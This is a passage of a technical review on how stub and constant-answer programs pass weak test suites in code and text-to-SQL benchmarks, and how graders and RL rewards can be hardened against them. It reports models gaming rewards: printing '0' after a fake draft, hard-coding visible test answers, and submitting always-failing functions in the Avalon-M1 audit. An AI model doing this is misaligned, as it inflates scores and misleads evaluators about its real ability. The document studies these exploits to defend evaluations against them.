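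Restraint also matters in tasks that require action, because an agent can make the requested change and also do something harmful. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, check only the parts of the state that the task concerns, so damage elsewhere can go unnoticed. A do-nothing run would pass a check that the rest of the state is unchanged, but it would still fail the task if the grader also required the requested change.

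## Adding tests that trivial programs fail

When a stub passes a whole test suite, the evaluator needs an input for which the correct answer differs from what the stub returns. The reference solution makes such inputs easy to recognise, because it gives the correct answer for any input the evaluator tries. (For GPU kernels, rescaled and negated inputs do this job.) The procedure is:

1. List the stubs that pass every existing test.
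2. For each one, run the reference solution on new valid inputs until it returns something the stub doesn't.
3. From these inputs, keep the smallest set that makes every stub fail. A simple way is to take the input that defeats the most stubs, then the one that defeats the most of the remaining stubs, and so on.
4. Add the most frequent expected value of the new suite to the list of stubs, and run them all again.

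### One function and five stubs

Suppose a task asks for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers a and b, the largest number that divides both. The evaluator tries five stubs, which return 0, 1, −1, a and b. The suite has twenty tests, all on pairs such as (8, 15) and (7, 9) that share no factor above 1, and no pair contains 1 itself. The expected value is always 1, so `return 1` passes every test and would also pass any new test of the same kind.

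The table compares those twenty tests with two new ones. Its last two rows are further wrong programs.

| Program | Twenty pairs, all → 1 | (12, 18) → 6 | (35, 28) → 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 0` | fails all | fail | fail |
| `return 1` | passes all | fail | fail |
| `return -1` | fails all | fail | fail |
| `return a` | fails all | fail | fail |
| `return b` | fails all | fail | fail |
| `return 6` | fails all | pass | fail |
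| `return max(a, b) % min(a, b)` | fails some | pass | pass |

The two new tests reject all five stubs, even without the other twenty tests. They also reject every other program that always returns the same number, since the expected outputs are 6 and 7.

The two new tests can't replace the original twenty. The program in the last row divides the larger number by the smaller and returns the remainder, which is one step of the usual method for finding the greatest common divisor. It passes both new tests but returns 7 instead of 1 for (8, 15). The best suite here is the original twenty tests plus (12, 18).

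Random search would have found that input quickly, because about 39% of random pairs of integers share a factor greater than 1. It would almost never find a Woodall number, so to test a function that checks for them, the evaluator has to build positive examples from the definition.

Yes/no tasks need tests for both answers, preferably several of each, so that a program with a hard-coded answer fails. Many contest problems include both answers in a single test by giving it several cases. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one test has four cases with the answers YES, NO, NO and YES, so a program that always prints the same answer fails it.

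### What larger suites change

An evaluator can also generate many tests instead of aiming at particular stubs. The studies of larger suites count every wrong program that the extra tests catch, so they don't show how many of those programs were trivial.

HumanEval+ comes from EvalPlus, a 2023 project by Liu, Xia and colleagues. A language model wrote some initial inputs, software mutated them into many more, and corrected reference solutions supplied the expected outputs. The larger test suites lowered models' pass@k by as much as 28.9%. The project also cut the suites to about 1/47 of their size, and they still caught nearly as many wrong programs, which suggests that most of the extra tests were redundant.

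Li and colleagues built AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system for contest problems, and a benchmark called CodeContests to go with it. For each benchmark in the table, they picked 50 problems that a small version of their model had solved and checked one passing program per problem by hand:

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% |
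| APPS | 21.0 | 60% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% |

Each percentage comes from 50 programs, so 4% is two programs. The final 4% on CodeContests is more impressive because the model had a million samples per problem there, compared with 200 on HumanEval. APPS has nearly three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval but twice the rate of wrong programs, so the number of tests alone is a poor guide to test quality.

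Two changes produced the drop from 62% to 4%, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. Li and colleagues generated new tests by mutating old inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping characters in a string. They also dropped problems from the evaluation sets unless at least five hidden or generated tests remained, with at least two different expected outputs. Checking for two different outputs takes almost no computation, and it stops any program that always prints the same output from passing the whole suite. It does not stop a program that returns its input, and a suite whose expected outputs are 199 NOs and one YES would still meet the requirement.

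Newer models also score lower when tests are added. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 232 problems from China's National Olympiad in Informatics and the International Collegiate Programming Contest, with an average of 32 official tests each. As the number of tests increased, every model's score fell, including those of OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest models at the time. Under strict scoring, adding tests can never raise a score, but the fall means that every model had written programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

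Official contest tests also have gaps. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes ARBITER, a system that looks for inputs on which accepted programs fail. One program had passed all the official tests of a USA Computing Olympiad problem. When given a one-element array whose minimum had to be 0, it ignored that condition and printed −1, although an array containing just 0 is a valid answer. The program had used a legitimate value internally to mean "nothing here".

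### Queries that return no rows

In text-to-SQL benchmarks, a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language of databases. The evaluator runs this query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. This measure, called execution accuracy, is the dominant one according to *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026).

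The database plays the part of the test input, and the default return is an empty result:

```sql
-- Reference: who in Sales earns more than 50,000?
SELECT name FROM staff WHERE dept = 'Sales' AND salary > 50000;

-- Stub: never returns a row
SELECT name FROM staff WHERE 1 = 0;
```

If nobody in the test database's sales department earns more than 50,000, the correct query and the stub both return nothing, so the stub passes. A query that misspells the department or selects salaries above five million also passes. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a particular problem when test data is sparse, because many different wrong queries then return nothing.

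The repair is to add rows to the database. One row makes the stub fail, and three more catch queries that are nearly right:

| Row to add | Wrong query that now fails |
|---|---|
| Sales, 60,000 | returns nothing |
| Sales, 40,000 | leaves out the salary condition |
| Marketing, 60,000 | leaves out the department condition |
| Sales, 50,000 | uses `>=` where the reference has `>` |

Finding data that gives a non-empty result can be difficult. *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers* (2022) describes this problem for a query that asks for years with at least 50 concerts, which returns nothing unless at least 50 rows share a year. The paper also found that many wrong queries passed when the reference result was 1, and it suggests treating 1 like an empty result when the query counts something.

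A result with many rows can still match by luck. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) mentions a generated query that left out a required DISTINCT, the keyword that removes repeated rows. The query passed because the database had no repeated values at the time.

Sometimes no test data will help because the reference query is wrong. One reference query in Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, selected cities with a population BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000. BETWEEN requires the smaller number first, so this query returns nothing on any database, and any other query that returns nothing will match it. The evaluator has to correct the reference before looking for better data.

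### Distilled test suites

*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) presents a method for generating such data automatically and applies it to the 1,034 questions in Spider's development set, which cover 20 database designs.

The first step is to make "neighbours" of each reference query by changing one thing at a time. For a query that selects people aged 34 or over whose name contains Alice, one neighbour replaces `>= 34` with `> 34`, another replaces 34 with 33, another looks for Bob, and another drops a condition. Neighbours are the SQL equivalent of small mutants in mutation testing, and the average reference query has 94 of them.

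The generator then fills databases with random values that respect each column's type and the links between tables. Purely random values would rarely include a 34-year-old named Alice, so the generator also uses constants from the reference query and close variants of them, such as 35 and "aAlicegg".

Finally, the method goes through the random databases one by one. It keeps a database only if the reference and some neighbour give different results on it but gave the same results on every database kept so far. This greedy search doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, but it reduced 1,000 random databases per design to an average of 42 per question.

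The method should usually catch a query that always returns nothing, even though the neighbours don't include one. A database can separate `>= 34` from `> 34` only if the reference query returns someone aged exactly 34, so an empty result is wrong on that database.

Spider's original databases did not distinguish 5% of the neighbours from their references. With the random databases this fell below 1%, and most of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the reference. For example, groups with a count above 1 are the same as groups whose count isn't 1, since a group always has at least one row. A few neighbours did differ from the reference, but the random databases didn't reveal the difference. For example, a query for dogs younger than the average age and one for dogs no older than the average give different results only if the database contains a dog of exactly average age, and random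 data rarely includes one.

Zhong and colleagues then rescored 21 systems that researchers had submitted to Spider's leaderboard. The original databases had inflated the systems' scores by 6.5 percentage points on average and 9.0 at worst, and by 11.0 and 17.6 points on the hardest questions. To look for wrong queries that still passed, they examined 100 queries that their test suites accepted but Spider's official metric, which compares the text of the clauses, rejected. All 100 were equivalent to the reference query. This is good evidence that the suites were reliable for the systems of 2020, but Zhong and colleagues advised checking again later, since researchers would start to optimize for the new measure.

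Building the suites took about a week on 16 processors. Running the reference queries on one processor took 75 minutes with the suites, compared with 1.2 minutes with the original databases. The data grew from about 0.1 GB to 3.3 GB. Testing on a single randomly generated database would have given the same verdicts on these 21 systems, but Zhong and colleagues still recommend the full suites.

### How evaluators score queries now

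Many evaluations still use one fixed database. *ReToolSQL* (2026) follows the official procedure of BIRD, a harder benchmark whose development set has 1,534 questions on 11 databases. The procedure runs both queries on the same database, converts each result to an unordered set of rows and requires the sets to be identical. A set holds each row only once, so this comparison can't detect, on any database, a missing DISTINCT that only adds repeated rows.

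In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much the fixed database matters on BIRD. Their tool translates both queries into logical formulas and has a solver search for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which the results differ. For two queries that filter on `id > 1` and `id > 2`, a single row with an id of 2 makes the results differ. The tool then runs both queries on that database to confirm the difference.

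Applying the tool to the passing queries of ten systems lowered their accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points and moved the first-place system to fourth. The tool couldn't analyse about 5% of the query pairs, which still counted as passes.

Wrong generated queries account for only a minority of this fall. In a random sample of 50 disagreements for the leading system, the generated query was the main cause in only 26%. In 10% the question was ambiguous, and in most of the others the reference query was wrong. If the sample is representative, about 54 of the system's 207 lost passes were undeserved, which accounts for 3.5 of the 13.5 points. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed on the fixed database and then disagreed with the reference on a new one. The reference was faulty in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in only two.

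The search now takes little computation. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (An and Rigger, 2026) presents SQLWitness, a tool that needs no solver. It fills tables from a very small set of values: 0, 1 and NULL (SQL's marker for a missing value), plus any constants in the two queries being compared and the numbers next to those constants. For a query that selects people aged 20 or over, it adds 19, 20 and 21. The tool then runs both queries on the actual database software, so any difference it reports is real.

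On 26,665 pairs of queries, SQLWitness averaged 0.12 seconds per pair and found more differences than the existing tools it was compared with. It can't prove that two queries always agree, but it is fast enough to run on every query that passes on the fixed database. An evaluator could then read the disagreements by hand to find which query is wrong.

### Automatic checks on the tests

The methods so far look for better inputs. A test with a good input can still accept almost anything if its assertions are weak, and software can detect many weak assertions by reading the test's code. *ProgramBench* has a list of 21 rules for this, most of which it grades as high or medium severity. The table shows some of them, with a trivial program that each kind of test lets through:

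| Pattern in the test | Severity | Program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No assertion, or only `pass` in the body | high | anything |
| Only assertion is that the return code is 0 | high | exits at once |
| Accepts any return code from a list | high | always fails with a listed code |
| Accepts either of two outcomes | high | always gives the same one |
| Looks for a piece of text under 15 characters | high | prints a common word or symbol |
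| Writes its own file of expected output | high | anything |
| Assertions only inside a loop, with no length check | medium | prints nothing |
| Checks that a file exists but not what it contains | medium | creates an empty file |

The loop problem takes one line to fix:

```python
rows = find_adults(people)
assert len(rows) == 3
for row in rows:
    assert row["age"] >= 18
```

An empty list now fails before the loop starts.

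Rules like these also flag good tests. ProgramBench's zstd test, which compares an intact file with a damaged one, checks only return codes. A high-severity rule forbids this, even though a program that always returns the same code would fail the test. It therefore makes sense that ProgramBench has an agent revise flagged tests instead of deleting them.

The rules also miss the fault in the divisor example, where all twenty tests expect the same answer. Each test compares an output with an exact expected value, so the tests satisfy the rules. Only running `return 1` or counting the distinct expected values reveals the fault.

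### Correct programs that new tests reject

Every new test can itself be wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) checked this on CodeContests, the same benchmark on which generated tests had worked so well, by running the solutions labeled correct against the benchmark's tests. Of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, 35 had solutions labeled correct that failed.

Some of the bad tests came from mutated inputs that broke the problem's rules. If a problem requires a number to be at least 1, a mutation may change it to 0, and correct programs can then behave differently. Li and colleagues had kept a mutated input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output on it, but this evidently missed some bad tests. A safer approach is to check each input against the problem's stated limits before running any solution on it.

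Other failures came from problems with several right answers. If a task asks for any route through a maze, a test that expects one particular route will reject the others. In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have more than one right answer. They keep a generated input only if two reference solutions give identical outputs on it.

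When a problem accepts several correct answers, a filter that keeps only the inputs on which two solutions agree can let trivial programs pass again. If a maze has many routes, the two solutions will often print different ones, and the filter drops the input. If the maze has no route, both solutions print −1 and the input stays. The remaining tests may then expect −1 far too often, so an evaluator who uses this filter should count how often each expected value appears.

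A better remedy is a checker, a small program that decides whether an output is valid instead of comparing it with one stored answer. Checkers are hard to write automatically. Fu and colleagues had a language model write them for 700 problems and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 tests. At first 334 met this standard, and 426 did after the model reviewed and corrected its work. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that faulty checkers more often reject right answers than accept wrong ones.

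Checkers can also be too lenient. *CodeHacker* (2026) looks for both faults by asking a language model to construct an invalid output that the checker accepts or a valid one that it rejects. Empty output and a bare −1 are obvious outputs to try first. Wang and colleagues avoided the issue in OJBench by leaving out problems that need a checker, which is simple but narrows what the benchmark covers.

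Generated databases can be unrealistic in a similar way. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a table of basketball results with a column for whether team A won and columns for both scores. In real data, a query for the games A won returns the same rows as a query for the games in which A scored more. A random database may contain games that A won with the lower score. The two queries then return different rows, and a sensible query fails.

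Many tests that a stub passes are legitimate edge cases, and some catch faults that no other test does, so deleting them can let faulty programs pass. ARBITER broke another accepted USA Computing Olympiad program with such a test. The problem involved cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors, and the test gave all 200,000 cows the same strategy. Every game is then a tie and the correct answer is 0, so a program that always prints 0 passes. The accepted program needed 40 billion loop steps and ran out of time.

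Some text-to-SQL systems discard candidate queries that return nothing, but *Memo-SQL* (2026) points out that a correct query often returns nothing, for example when someone asks a newly launched shop for its biggest spenders on electronics. A text-to-SQL benchmark should include such a question too, and run the same query on a second database where the correct result isn't empty.

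## Scoring and rewards when a constant answer passes some tests

Even a good test suite usually contains a few tests that a stub passes. These tests do no harm under strict scoring, where a program must pass every test, as long as the stub fails at least one other test. Under partial credit, the stub earns points for each test it passes.

Strict scoring also matches what users want, since few people have a use for a program that gets 14 results right out of 20. However, it gives a program that mishandles one rare case the same zero as a program that crashes immediately. One faulty test in 20 can give every correct program a zero, where partial credit would give it 19 points. And if a benchmark is so hard that every model solves almost none of it, strict scores can't show which model is closest.

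Strict scoring is safer for published scores. Anyone who needs the finer scale of partial credit should first measure how much credit a trivial program earns and then correct for it.

### Subtracting the floor

Suppose a task has 20 tests, of which 9 expect `[]` and the other 11 each expect a different list. The best trivial program is `return []`, which scores 9/20, so the task's floor is 0.45. If s is a program's score and b is the floor, the corrected score is

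(s − b) / (1 − b)

A program that passes 14 of the 20 tests scores 0.70 before the correction and (0.70 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.45 after it. The stub's score drops to 0, and a perfect program still scores 1. If a program passes every test that the stub passes, its corrected score is the share of the remaining tests that it passes, which is 5 of 11 here.

The evaluator should correct each task's score before averaging. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on a task with a floor of 0.9, and 0.6 on a task with a floor of 0.1. The corrected scores are 0 and 0.56, which average 0.28. Averaging first gives a score of 0.75 and a floor of 0.5, so the corrected score is 0.50, nearly twice as high.

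The correction works poorly when the floor is very high. On the three Woodall tests the floor is two-thirds, so a full pass scores 1 and everything else scores 0 or less, which removes partial credit, as strict scoring does. On a task with a floor of 0.9, a program that crashes scores −9, which can outweigh the scores from many other tasks in the average. Setting negative scores to zero prevents this, but it lets programs that guess at random score above zero on average, so rebalancing the tests is better.

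The formula also works for a whole benchmark under strict scoring, with b as the share of tasks that a trivial program passes. On τ-bench's airline tasks, GPT-4o scores 35% and an agent that does nothing scores 38%, so the formula gives GPT-4o about −5%.

### Constant answers in the Avalon-M1 audit

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents. They used 147 environments, each a set of tasks with its own grader, and audited them every one to three days during training. They had to fix constant-answer floors, the scores a model can get by always giving the same answer, in 16 environments.

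One environment asked the agents to write a driver for OpenGL ES 2, a graphics standard. Such a driver has to compile valid shaders, which are small programs that run on the graphics chip, and reject invalid ones. In 93% of the shader-compile cases visible to the agents, the correct result was a failure to compile. The three best sessions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from a compile function that always reported failure. That function alone contributed at least 0.57, while the best genuine driver scored 0.37 in total.

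In another environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact program format that web browsers can run. A program that printed "error" for every module scored 28.74, 75% of the best honest result. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended at exactly that score.

A cluster of identical scores is a warning sign because genuine attempts at a large task rarely fail in the same way. One interpreter may mishandle division and another memory, so they fail different tests and their scores differ. Programs that always print "error" pass the same tests and get the same score, even if their code looks different.

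Some clusters of scores have causes other than constant answers. With only five tests there are six possible scores, so many programs will share one. Programs that crash cluster at zero. A group of easy tests can also produce a cluster if most programs pass those and nothing else. The quickest way to tell whether a constant answer could explain a cluster is to run the stubs and see whether one of them gets that score.

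The shader driver would not have shown up this way, because each team combined the always-failing function with some real work and ended at a slightly different total. To catch such cases, Zarov and colleagues also took the three best sessions in each environment, rebuilt each submitted program from the record of edits and examined what it did.

Some score floors came from trivial answers that varied with the input. In an environment about planning chemical syntheses, agents had to propose the starting materials for a given product, and the grader measured how similar these were to the true ones. Submitting the product as its own starting material scored 0.67, because a product shares most of its structure with its starting materials. Genuine but wrong attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. In some machine-learning environments, a model that predicted the average value for every input scored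 highly, because the scoring scale started below that model's performance.

### Youden's J

Floor subtraction can give a useful program a negative score on a lopsided yes/no task. Suppose 7 of 100 shaders are valid and 93 are invalid. A driver that accepts 5 of the valid ones and rejects 85 of the invalid ones is right 90 times. Rejecting everything is right 93 times, so the driver's corrected score is (0.90 − 0.93) / (1 − 0.93), or about −0.43. Yet the driver clearly distinguishes valid shaders from invalid ones, which the constant answer doesn't.

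For this kind of task Zarov and colleagues used Youden's J, a measure from medical statistics:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of valid cases that the program accepts, and specificity is the share of invalid cases that it rejects. The driver gets 5/7 + 85/93 − 1, or about 0.63. Whatever the proportion of valid cases, a program that rejects everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and a program that accepts everything gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

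One cryptography environment used another formula that looks just as sensible. It gave the agents test cases in groups, some valid and some invalid, and multiplied the pass rates on the two kinds. A constant verdict gets zero, because one of the two rates is zero. But a program that flips a coin for each case gets half of each kind right on average, and 0.5 × 0.5 is a quarter:

| Program | Valid cases accepted | Invalid cases rejected | Product | J |
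|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rejects | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The driver above | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More generally, a program that accepts each case with probability q, regardless of what the case contains, scores q(1 − q) on the product, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at q = 1/2. Its average J is q + (1 − q) − 1, which is zero for every q. Zarov and colleagues simulated such a guesser and found that it would have scored about 12,200 in the cryptography environment, compared with 1,500 for the partial reference implementation.

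A guesser's J is zero only on average. With one valid case and one invalid case, a coin flip gets both right a quarter of the time (J = 1), one right half the time (J = 0) and neither right a quarter of the time (J = −1). If the grader sets negative values to zero, the average rises from 0 to 0.25, the same as the average reward from the product. The effect shrinks as the number of cases grows, so a grader that uses J should have plenty of cases of both kinds or keep negative values.

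### Balanced credit and the rule for stubs

Balanced per-class credit extends the idea to tasks with more than two possible answers. The grader computes the pass rate for each expected answer and averages the rates, so a common answer counts no more than a rare one. With four possible answers, any constant answer scores 1/4, and subtracting 1/4 brings its score to zero. With two possible answers, the amount to subtract is 1/2, and the corrected score is half of J.

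Zarov and colleagues also gave credit for trivially answerable cases in proportion to the pass rate on the other cases. This suits the task with nine empty lists, where getting the non-empty lists right is much stronger evidence that a program works than getting the empty ones right. The table compares the corrections for `return []` and two programs that each pass 14 of the 20 tests. The balanced row treats "empty" and "not empty" as two classes and subtracts the floor of 1/2.

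| | `return []` | Passes 9 of 9 empty, 5 of 11 others | Passes 3 of 9 empty, 11 of 11 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Floor subtracted | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Balanced, floor subtracted | 0 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Empty cases in proportion to the others | 0 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Plain floor subtraction gives the last two programs the same score. Balanced credit ranks them in the wrong order, because it gives the nine empty cases as much weight as the eleven others. Only the proportional rule ranks the program that solves every non-trivial case higher. That rule would be a poor choice for an evenly balanced yes/no task, since a constant that gets all the "non-trivial" cases right would keep half the points.

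Every stub should score about zero, whichever formula the grader uses. Zarov and colleagues wrote automatic tests to check that the grader does this for programs that always pass, always fail, print nothing or give a constant answer. All of these would have scored zero under the product formula, so the tests should also include a random guesser. An evaluator can make its results repeatable by basing each verdict on the name of the test case.

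### A reward of 0.2 for a wrong answer

Tests that a constant answer can pass make benchmark scores too high, and when used in training, they can also change what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each program it writes and becomes more likely to write programs like those with higher rewards.

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, trained small open models to solve contest problems in less common programming languages such as Lua and Fortran. They normally used a strict reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. In one experiment they trained Qwen 3 4B on Lua and also paid 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. The table gives pass@1, in percent, on problems held out from the training set and on a version of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems:

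| Reward | Held-out problems | LiveCodeBench version |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 24.76 | 23.00 |
| With 0.2 for a wrong answer, first run | 13.33 | 18.57 |
| With 0.2 for a wrong answer, second run | 15.62 | 20.16 |

The paper's text makes the comparison with the Fortran model, but the correct comparison is with the Lua model, which is the strict row in the table.

The drop on LiveCodeBench may be partly due to chance. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues made two other strict runs while choosing their settings, and these scored 19.87 and 21.58. The drop on the held-out problems is far larger and appears in both runs, although that set has only 105 problems.

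The training records also show that the average reward from wrong answers rose faster than the average reward from right ones. In the outputs that the researchers inspected, models often introduced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that always printed "0". When the researchers instead based the reward only on the tests shown in the prompt, models were very likely to hard-code the answers to those tests.

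### One group of 32 samples

The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), magnifies small rewards. For each problem the model writes a group of programs, 32 in Agnostics, and the method compares each reward R with the rest of the group:

advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that 8 of the 32 programs print "0" and earn 0.2, and the other 24 crash and earn nothing:

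- The mean reward is 8 × 0.2 / 32 = 0.05.
- The mean of the squared rewards is 8 × 0.04 / 32 = 0.01, so the variance is 0.01 − 0.05² = 0.0075 and the standard deviation is about 0.087.
- Each program that prints "0" has an advantage of (0.2 − 0.05) / 0.087, or about +1.73.
- Each program that crashes has an advantage of (0 − 0.05) / 0.087, or about −0.58.

Training therefore strongly reinforces printing "0". With the strict reward, all 32 programs would get zero, so the group would have no effect on the model.

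Making the reward smaller doesn't help. If the group contains only two different rewards, their size cancels out, so a reward of 0.001 would give the same +1.73. Floor subtraction doesn't help either, because it subtracts one number from every reward in the group and divides them all by another, which leaves the advantages unchanged. It works only if the grader also sets negative results to zero. Programs that print "0" and programs that crash then get the same reward, and only a program that scores above the floor gets a positive advantage.

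Training still reinforces printing "0" when one program in the group is correct. If one of the crashing programs were correct instead, its advantage would be about +4.9, but printing "0" would still have an advantage of about +0.64. Training discourages the fixed "0" only when the group's mean reward exceeds 0.2, which takes five correct programs alongside the eight that print "0". Five is a lot on hard problems. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained the same model on Fortran with the strict reward, 6.64% of its programs were correct, or about two in every 32.

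Some methods leave out the division. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) just subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group, so each program that prints "0" has an advantage of only about 0.15. A correct program's advantage would be several times larger.

### The case for partial credit

Developers keep using partial credit because, on hard tasks, a strict reward is often zero for every program. Under GRPO, a group of programs has no effect on training if they all fail or all pass. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on contest problems with a strict reward in *Beyond Binary*, typically 60% to 70% of the groups had no effect, so most of the computing time spent on writing programs was wasted.

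*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking result in favour of partial credit. The researchers built puzzles from the game Manufactoria, in which a small factory has to accept or reject robots according to the pattern of colours on a tape. The factory is a program in a language the researchers made up, so the model can't have seen it before. Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each.

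The strict reward produced no progress on this family of problems. Rewarding the share of tests passed led to quick progress for about 100 steps, but training then stalled with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Sun and colleagues next used partial credit only as a warm-up before switching to the strict reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The model then suddenly learned the method, and by the end it could solve the whole family.

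We would expect the stall under partial credit alone if constant answers were receiving much of the reward. A factory that rejects every robot passes every test whose tape lacks the required pattern. Other half-right factories could also cause a stall, so the result doesn't show that constant answers were responsible. Switching to the strict reward removes the credit for both kinds of factory.

### A reward for printing anything

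Sijwali and Saha went further and paid for steps that come before any test passes. In *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), they describe the failures they saw when they benchmarked open models on contest problems. About 60% of the failures printed a wrong answer and about 25% printed nothing. Some of the silent programs computed a value and then left out the print statement. A strict reward gives these programs the same zero as a syntax error, so they designed a reward with stages:

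| What the program does | Reward for function |
|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

The program `print(0)` gets a functional score of at least 0.6 on every task, and 0.70 if a quarter of the tests expect 0. A program that computes the right answer but doesn't print it gets only 0.4. The full reward weights the functional score at 0.6 and a security score at 0.4. Because `print(0)` contains nothing insecure, it gets the full security score, so with a functional score of 0.6, its total reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 out of 1.

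Sijwali and Saha ran only a small pilot, with 20 problems per model, which can't show whether this floor did any harm. After reinforcement learning, the best version wrote valid Python for 60% of the problems, up from 45%, and passed at least one test on only one problem. Two other versions wrote valid Python less often than the starting model. They list a comparison with a strict reward as future work.

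*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* reports a larger test of rewards for early stages. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models on hard problems with several kinds of reward, including one that required only valid syntax, which a function containing just `pass` fully satisfies. The syntax reward made little difference to the two models that write code from left to right. For DiffuCoder, which repeatedly refines a whole text, it lowered the share of HumanEval tasks solved from 65.2% to 49.4%. The researchers suspect reward hacking, though the scores alone aren't enough to tell what kind of program the model wrote instead.

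They also compared adding the rewards together with introducing them one at a time, moving to the next once the model's recent average on the current one passed a threshold. With rewards for format, syntax and test results, DiffuCoder solved 48.8% of HumanEval when the rewards were added together and up to 61.6% when they were introduced in sequence. Syntax rewards are evidently less harmful if they stop once the model can produce valid syntax, but even the better result was below the 65.2% it scored without this training.

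Reordering the tests is an easy defence if the reward depends on their order. *RefineRL* (2026) counts only the tests that a program passes before its first failure, then squares their share of the total, so that early passes count for less. In the example with nine empty lists, `return []` scores 0.45², or about 0.20, if those nine tests come first, and zero if a test with a non-empty expected result comes first. An evaluator who uses such a reward can start with a test that every stub fails.

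### Strict and partial rewards compared

Several studies have trained the same model with both kinds of reward. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, where the partial reward is simply the share of tests passed:

| Model and problems | Strict reward | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench and LeetCode | 46.4 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench and LeetCode | 40.6 | 40.9 |
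| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench and LeetCode | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Codeforces | 31.6 | 29.4 |
| Klear-Reasoner, LiveCodeBench | 59.2 | 61.0 |

The first three rows come from the most careful comparison, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026). They changed only the reward. Under GRPO, partial credit made the DeepSeek model learn faster at first, but the lead disappeared. With 16 attempts per problem, the strict reward led in every comparison, by about two points.

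Li and colleagues also tried a warm-up with partial credit for the first third of training, then switched to the strict reward. The warm-up barely changed the DeepSeek model's final score. This is consistent with the Manufactoria result, because the DeepSeek model could already solve many of the training problems, so the strict reward was not stuck at zero.

To find out why partial credit helped so little, they examined 392 tasks on which every program in a group had failed. A language model sorted the programs into those close to a correct solution and those using a wrong approach, such as a heuristic fitted to the tests or a method that was too slow. There were programs of both kinds for 318 tasks, and on 116 of these, some program with a wrong approach passed more tests than every near-correct one. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time,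 while a program with the right method and a small mistake scored lower. The share of tests passed doesn't measure how close a program is to being right, and trivial programs are an extreme case of this problem.

The Codeforces row comes from Wang and colleagues, who attribute the result to the number of easy tests. For 53% of the problems in their training source, more than 90% of the tests were each passed by over 80% of the model's programs. A program could therefore beat the group's average by passing a few more easy tests, without making progress on the hard ones. They gave less weight to tests that many programs pass and to tests that are similar in difficulty to many others. Combined with a strict reward, this raised the Codeforces score to 40.4%, well above the score for either reward in the table.

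These weights reduce the reward for constant answers but don't remove it. Every test keeps some weight, so a stub that passes one test still gets a higher reward than a program that passes none.

In the last row, *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports that partial credit produced higher and steadier rewards during training, and a final score 1.8 points higher. Differences of this size in both directions suggest that the choice matters little when a model already solves a fair share of its training problems. It matters more on problems the model can't solve at all, where a reward for passing some tests is also most likely to reward constant answers.

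### Relaxed thresholds for training data

Partial credit can also determine which programs a model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects programs, discards those that fail the tests and trains a model to imitate the rest. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) varied the share of tests a program had to pass to be kept. They trained on the same number of programs each time and averaged three runs. Keeping programs that passed at least 60% or 80% of the tests generally produced better models than requiring 100%.

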